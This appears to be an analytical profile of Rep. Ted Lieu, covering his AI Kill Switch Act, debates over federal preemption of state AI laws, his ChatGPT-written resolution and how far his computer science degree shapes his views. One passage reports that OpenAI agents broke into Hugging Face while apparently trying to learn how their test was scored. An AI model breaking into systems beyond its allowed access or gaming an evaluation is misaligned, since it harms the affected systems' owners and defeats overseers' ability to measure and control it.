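Lieu answers that the government already has this power but lacks proper rules for it. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he wrote that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" in June and had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein also argued in June that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

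This is a good argument for having rules, and the bill's appeals and reports to Congress would improve on what happened in June. It is less convincing as an argument that the bill would restrain a hostile administration, because the government would keep its export-control power and gain the bill's powers too. Lieu also wrote that officials would "restrict first" and order a shutdown only when nothing less would work. The bill requires proportionality but doesn't require officials to try milder measures first.

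CyberScoop's main argument is about security. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access to private messages, in which researchers soon found a flaw. The comparison is not very close, though it is awkward for Lieu, who had campaigned against backdoors. His bill gives the authorities no access to a company's systems, and the company itself carries out the order. Firms that run models on their own servers can mostly stop them already.

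CyberScoop argues more persuasively that switching off a model could itself do serious damage if banks and power grids rely on it, and that foreign customers may not want software that Washington can turn off. The bill does tell the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Three months after the bill's introduction, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) still called it "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, on what, and when.

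The sponsors say that 86% of voters support them, citing a poll by the AI Policy Institute. As they describe it, the poll asked about requiring companies to keep a working off switch, which is the less controversial half of the bill. The figure doesn't show how voters feel about letting the Department of Homeland Security use the switch.

### A federal floor for state AI laws

The Kill Switch Act leaves state AI laws almost untouched. Its one clear exception is to exempt companies' confidential reports from state public-records laws. Lieu has also taken a position on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which has divided Congress more than any other question about AI regulation.

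Lieu has supported federal preemption of state law in some cases. His encryption bill would have completely preempted state laws on backdoors. In December 2025, Broadband Breakfast reported that he accepted that federal AI rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". His office said that only Congress, not a presidential order, could displace them. By November 2026, he said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, which states could not exceed, and wanted a floor, or national minimum.

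That put him at odds with Obernolte, his former task force partner. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they and four other members introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits and report incidents. As introduced, it would also bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas. Its sponsors wanted a uniform national standard to replace what they called a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

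FRONTIER mostly covers checking models and disclosing risks, while Lieu's bill covers intervening once something has gone wrong. Congress could pass both, but preemption of state laws is the main obstacle to Lieu supporting them together. The disagreement narrowed on 19 November, when Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one, but she had not released new bill text by the end of the month. Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which he had promised for the autumn and which would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

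At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed in the lame duck session, before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and its unfinished bills expire. He can reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and he will be caucus chair. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, though *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) described AI as one of the few policy areas with support in both parties.

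### Four measures became law

Two of the technology measures described here became California laws, and two became federal law as parts of larger acts, all before 2023. The encryption, device-label, facial recognition, commission, nuclear and AI risk-management bills failed. The American Leadership in AI Act and the Kill Switch Act are pending.

Such a count is a poor measure of influence. Most bills in Congress fail regardless of who writes them, and many that succeed pass as part of another member's bill. The official record lists Hurd as the sponsor of the SECURE Technology Act, so a simple count would give Lieu no credit for the Homeland Security programme. Counting it as his would ignore the senators whose version had got further. The count also gives a narrow rule on reporting software flaws the same weight as a law on nuclear launch. It leaves out the task force, where Lieu helped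 write recommendations that later bills drew on, including bills he didn't sponsor.

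## What Lieu and others say about his technical background

The phrase "a congressman who codes" comes from the headline of an op-ed by Lieu (2023), *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, which The New York Times published on 23 January 2023. In the article, he claims only a computer science degree and doesn't mention writing code. Newspaper editors usually write headlines, so the phrase may not be his, though his office reposted the article under that title.

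### The op-ed and the ChatGPT resolution

Lieu used ChatGPT, then less than two months old, to write the opening paragraph of an op-ed on why AI should be regulated. He asked for an "attention grabbing" start, and it produced a warning about autonomous weapons in the streets, biased decisions and devastating cyberattacks. He then told readers that ChatGPT had written the paragraph and said he was surprised by how well it reflected his views. This was less surprising than he suggested, because his prompt had specified which side to argue.

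In the rest of the article, Lieu argues for a new federal agency. He describes a crash in a San Francisco tunnel that injured nine people after Tesla's self-driving software apparently malfunctioned. He also objects to facial recognition, which is less accurate for people with darker skin and which Madison Square Garden had used to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. He argues that Congress couldn't pass a separate law for every use of AI, since his own facial recognition bill took more than two years to write. He says an agency could move faster, employ experts and reverse its mistakes. He doubts that Congress would create one immediately, so he proposes starting with an expert commission.

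Lieu's argument is mostly a lawyer's argument about who should make the rules, and someone who had never programmed could have written it. His main precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs even though their effects on millions of people are hard to predict. One weakness of the comparison is that the FDA judges whether a drug works for a particular condition, while a general chatbot has no single purpose to judge it by.

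Three days after the op-ed, Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written in full. He had told the program that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) called the 168-word result indistinguishable from the work of congressional staff, though this is less impressive because such resolutions are formulaic.

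*Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Lieu's office, includes the resolution's full text. The resolution calls on Congress to focus on AI so that the technology is safe, ethical and widely beneficial, but it never mentions regulation. TIME described it that year as a call for Congress to regulate AI. The House didn't adopt the resolution, which would have had no legal force, but it was very good publicity, and profiles of Lieu still mention it.

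### How his view of AI risk changed

In May 2023 Lieu signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. Lieu's op-ed four months earlier did not mention extinction or people losing control of AI.

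He was still wary of regulating too much. That summer he told TIME that the United States should avoid rules that harm innovation and that other countries don't have, "unless we actually have to". Axios (2025) quoted him in February as saying that America could both lead the world in AI innovation and keep it safe.

Lieu sounded more urgent by November 2025, when he said in a TEDx talk in Los Angeles that it was "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (2025). The first danger he listed was AI "that can destroy the world". He compared the situation to the 1930s, when Congress gave the FDA its modern powers only after a medicine containing antifreeze had killed more than 100 people.

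Lieu told The Hill in July 2026 that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had advanced much faster than he had thought possible (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). A month later he wrote about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, and by then his main concern was loss of control. He wrote that if he sent his son to buy milk with $4 and the price had gone up to $5, the boy would come home without milk rather than rob a bank to make up the difference. An AI agent fixed on its goal, he argued, lacks that common sense.

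The milk story explains well how a system can do damage while pursuing a harmless goal. Lieu's conclusion that advanced models "will stop at nothing" goes further than one break-in can support. He also wrote that the model was looking for the answer key to its test, but METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

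Lieu's signature on the extinction statement shows that he took the worst risks seriously in 2023, so he mostly changed his emphasis later. His proposals changed more, from a new agency in 2023 to an emergency shutdown power for an existing department by 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he had also privately suggested a select committee on AI to House Democratic leaders. Neither the shutdown power nor the committee goes nearly as far as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, announced that September, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

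### Three computer science graduates or four?

Lieu often mentions how few members of Congress share his degree, but the number he gives has changed. In about 2015, he called himself one of four in an endorsement of TechCongress, a programme that places technology experts in congressional offices. The South Bay Cities Council of Governments' *Congressman Lieu Bio*, posted in 2021, gives the same number. He said he was one of three in the 2023 op-ed and again in August 2026.

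Lieu's current figure is therefore three, but there is no official count to check it against. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) counts lawyers, doctors and car dealership owners, but not computer science graduates.

The number may have dropped from four to three because Will Hurd left the House in January 2021. Hurd, the Texas Republican who sponsored the SECURE Technology Act, has a computer science degree. But Selvin (2023), in *Congressman Ted Lieu*, a profile for a UCLA magazine, still put the number at four that autumn. She counted members with a computer science "background", which is a looser test than a degree.

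The number depends on which qualifications count. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in 2025, studied computer science at Louisiana State University. Jay Obernolte, Lieu's former task force partner, has a bachelor's degree in engineering and a master's in artificial intelligence. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, a former programmer, has a two-year associate degree in computing. Lieu, Scalise and Obernolte make three, and Rosen would make four. Neither Lieu nor Selvin names the others, so this is only a guess at how they counted.

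Counts of engineers vary even more. The U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) lists 21 members with engineering degrees, including Scalise and Obernolte but not Lieu. The Congressional Research Service, which counts members by occupation, found nine engineers in the House.

An award citation that Lieu's office reposted in *Rep. Lieu Named 2025 DC "Tech Titan"* (2025) calls him the "highest-ranking Democrat in the House with a computer-science degree". Steve Scalise, a Republican who also has a computer-science degree, ranked above him.

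Lieu has been modest about his own programming, jokingly calling himself a "recovering" computer science major. His Stanford Daily interview, Selvin's profile, TIME's entry and his two op-eds on AI do not mention any program he has written since college.

Lieu tries out AI tools. In about August 2025 he had an AI agent pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, which published it. This didn't require him to write code, but he did set up a new email account for the agent because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one.

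### Three appearances as a technical explainer

Lieu made his clearest technical argument in April 2015, a few months into his first term, at a House hearing on encryption. He said that a way of decrypting messages "only for good guys" was "technologically stupid". Most cryptographers agree, because criminals and foreign spies can exploit an opening built for the police. Lieu also objected on constitutional grounds, telling law enforcement to "just follow the damn Constitution".

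A year later he took part in a phone-hacking demonstration on the CBS programme 60 Minutes, which aired on 17 April 2016. CBS lent him an iPhone, and he agreed to use it knowing that hackers would attack it. Karsten Nohl, a German security researcher, and his team needed only the phone's number. They exploited a flaw in Signalling System No. 7, the network that phone companies use to route calls and texts to one another, which let them record Lieu's calls and follow his movements.

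CBS introduced Lieu as a Stanford computer science graduate and a member of the House committee that oversaw information technology. Nohl covered most of the technical details, while Lieu explained why they mattered, noting that the president had once called him on his mobile phone. After the broadcast, Lieu asked the committee to investigate. His degree made him a natural choice, but any member of Congress could have filled the same role.

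At the Google hearing on 11 December 2018, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the company of rigging search results against conservatives, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, denied. Lieu searched for Scalise on his phone and found favourable coverage. He then searched for Steve King, an Iowa Republican known for racist remarks, and found a critical article. He asked Pichai to confirm that nobody at Google was adjusting King's results by hand, and advised his colleagues, "If you want positive search results, do positive things."

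It was effective theatre but weak evidence about bias, because two searches prove very little and a ranking system can favour one side without anyone editing individual results. A computer scientist would normally want many searches and a fair basis for comparison, whereas Lieu asked a leading question he already knew the answer to, as a former prosecutor might.

### Praise and criticism

Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who met Lieu when both were Stanford students, praised his political judgement in Selvin's profile. She said he represents a more left-wing area than hers but understands that Democrats need "a spectrum of solutions". She also supported his bill on AI and nuclear launch. Her praise is hardly independent, because she is an old friend and Lieu helped her find her way around Washington when she arrived.

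Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI, commented on the bill rather than Lieu's expertise. She told Selvin that she supported Lieu's proposed AI commission but that it was "so late in the game". She feared the commission would be "too beholden to industry" and wanted more of the discussion to happen in public.

Journalists have given his degree more weight. TIME put him on its 2023 list of influential people in AI and wrote that he "would know" about the technology because he was one of three members with the degree. The New Republic wrote in the introduction to its interview with him, *There's a Lot We Don't Know*, that his studies "led him logically" to AI.

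Matt Stoller, a writer who campaigns against corporate monopolies, wrote on the day the op-ed appeared that there was "no way to square" Lieu's call for regulation with his "libertarian view that regulation of algorithms is unconstitutional". Stoller had some reason to describe Lieu's view that way, because the day after the Google hearing Lieu had told CNN that he would love to regulate the content of speech but that the First Amendment prevented it.

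Stoller's criticism is fair for social media, because the op-ed blames social media algorithms for helping to radicalise terrorists, and any law about what those algorithms recommend would raise free speech problems. The criticism is much less persuasive for self-driving cars or police use of facial recognition, where the government would be regulating conduct.

In October 2026, an article excerpted on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Lieu's website reported that critics considered the AI kill switches proposed by various politicians "more political theater than workable policy".

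### How much does the degree explain?

If studying computer science led members of Congress to a particular view of AI, those with technical training should broadly agree. They don't.

| Member | Education | Technical work | Position on AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu, Democrat | Computer science, political science, law | None on record | Federal shutdown power, with states free to exceed federal rules |
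| Jay Obernolte, Republican | Engineering, AI | Founded a video game studio | Federal audits and disclosure, with tighter limits on state rules |
| Steve Scalise, Republican | Computer science | Systems engineer | Limits on state rules |
| Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Business, law | None on record | Federal shutdown power |

Obernolte has the strongest claim to be the congressman who codes, since he ran a software company. He worries less about runaway machines than Lieu does. He told The New York Times, in an interview quoted by The New American, that he spends a lot of time explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers of AI won't come from "evil robots". In July 2026 Lieu objected to Obernolte's limits on state laws on the grounds that nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years. Lieu's objection is partly a technical judgement, and Obernolte, who has more technical training,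 reached a different conclusion.

Moran came to the Kill Switch Act without any technical training. He is a lawyer from Tyler, Texas, who ran the government of Smith County before entering Congress. In November 2026 he became a co-chair of a new bipartisan group (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Lieu and Obernolte are both founding members. Moran wrote the bill with Lieu, although his tone is more cautious than Lieu's, and in September he wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

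Lieu's arguments reflect his legal training more than his computer science degree. His case for a shutdown law is largely about procedure, and his objections to surveillance and encryption backdoors are partly constitutional. But 31% of House members have practised law, according to the Congressional Research Service, and few of them have made AI a speciality. His computer science degree probably helps explain why he chose the subject, even if it doesn't explain his conclusions.

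Lieu's committee seats may also help explain his technology bills. The Judiciary Committee deals with police powers and civil liberties, which fits his facial recognition bill, and Foreign Affairs oversees the State Department, whose security flaws he wrote a bill about. Moran sat on both committees with him in 2023 and 2024, which may be how they came to work together. However, members can request seats, so Lieu's assignments may reflect his interests as much as shape them.

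Lieu's concern about nuclear weapons predates his AI work. He and Ed Markey first introduced their bill against a nuclear first strike in September 2016, more than six years before their bill on AI and nuclear launch. Barack Obama was still president then, so the bill didn't begin as a response to Donald Trump. Houlahan told Selvin that she and Lieu had a "common heritage" in wanting people to stay involved in nuclear decisions, and she may well have meant the Air Force, where both served.

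Lieu's technical background has more clearly brought him attention and invitations. TIME cited the degree when it put him on its list, and his official biography, *Meet Ted*, mentions talks at AI conferences at Harvard and Cornell. In BakerHostetler's *TRANSCRIPT 37th Annual Legislative Seminar Congressman Ted Lieu D CA* (2026), the host recalls an earlier visit when Lieu asked how many in the audience used AI and only a couple raised their hands.

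Lieu's technical background probably helped him get assignments too. House leaders chose him and Obernolte to run the AI task force, and since few members of Congress have technical degrees, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that both men do. But Lieu had become vice chair of the Democratic caucus in January 2023, the same month as the op-ed, so his party rank could have brought him some of the same opportunities. He now co-chairs Hakeem Jeffries's Democratic commission on AI with Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, neither of whom has a technical degree.

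### The Air Force lawyer on the boat strikes

On military questions, Lieu instead cites his years in the JAG Corps. In September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. Two men survived and were clinging to the wreck when Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second strike, which killed them.

After mentioning his service as a JAG officer, Lieu told reporters on 2 December, "Killing shipwrecked survivors is a war crime" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Top Democrat, a former JAG, says killing shipwrecked survivors*, 2025). He cited the Defense Department's law of war manual, which gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House maintained that Bradley had acted lawfully.

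This credential is stronger than the computing one because Lieu practised military law throughout his Air Force career. The manual is public, though, and supports his point regardless of his background. He had less basis for saying he could "guarantee" that a future administration would prosecute those responsible if Trump's did not. He was right that no time limit applies to war crimes that kill people, but a presidential pardon could still prevent a federal prosecution.
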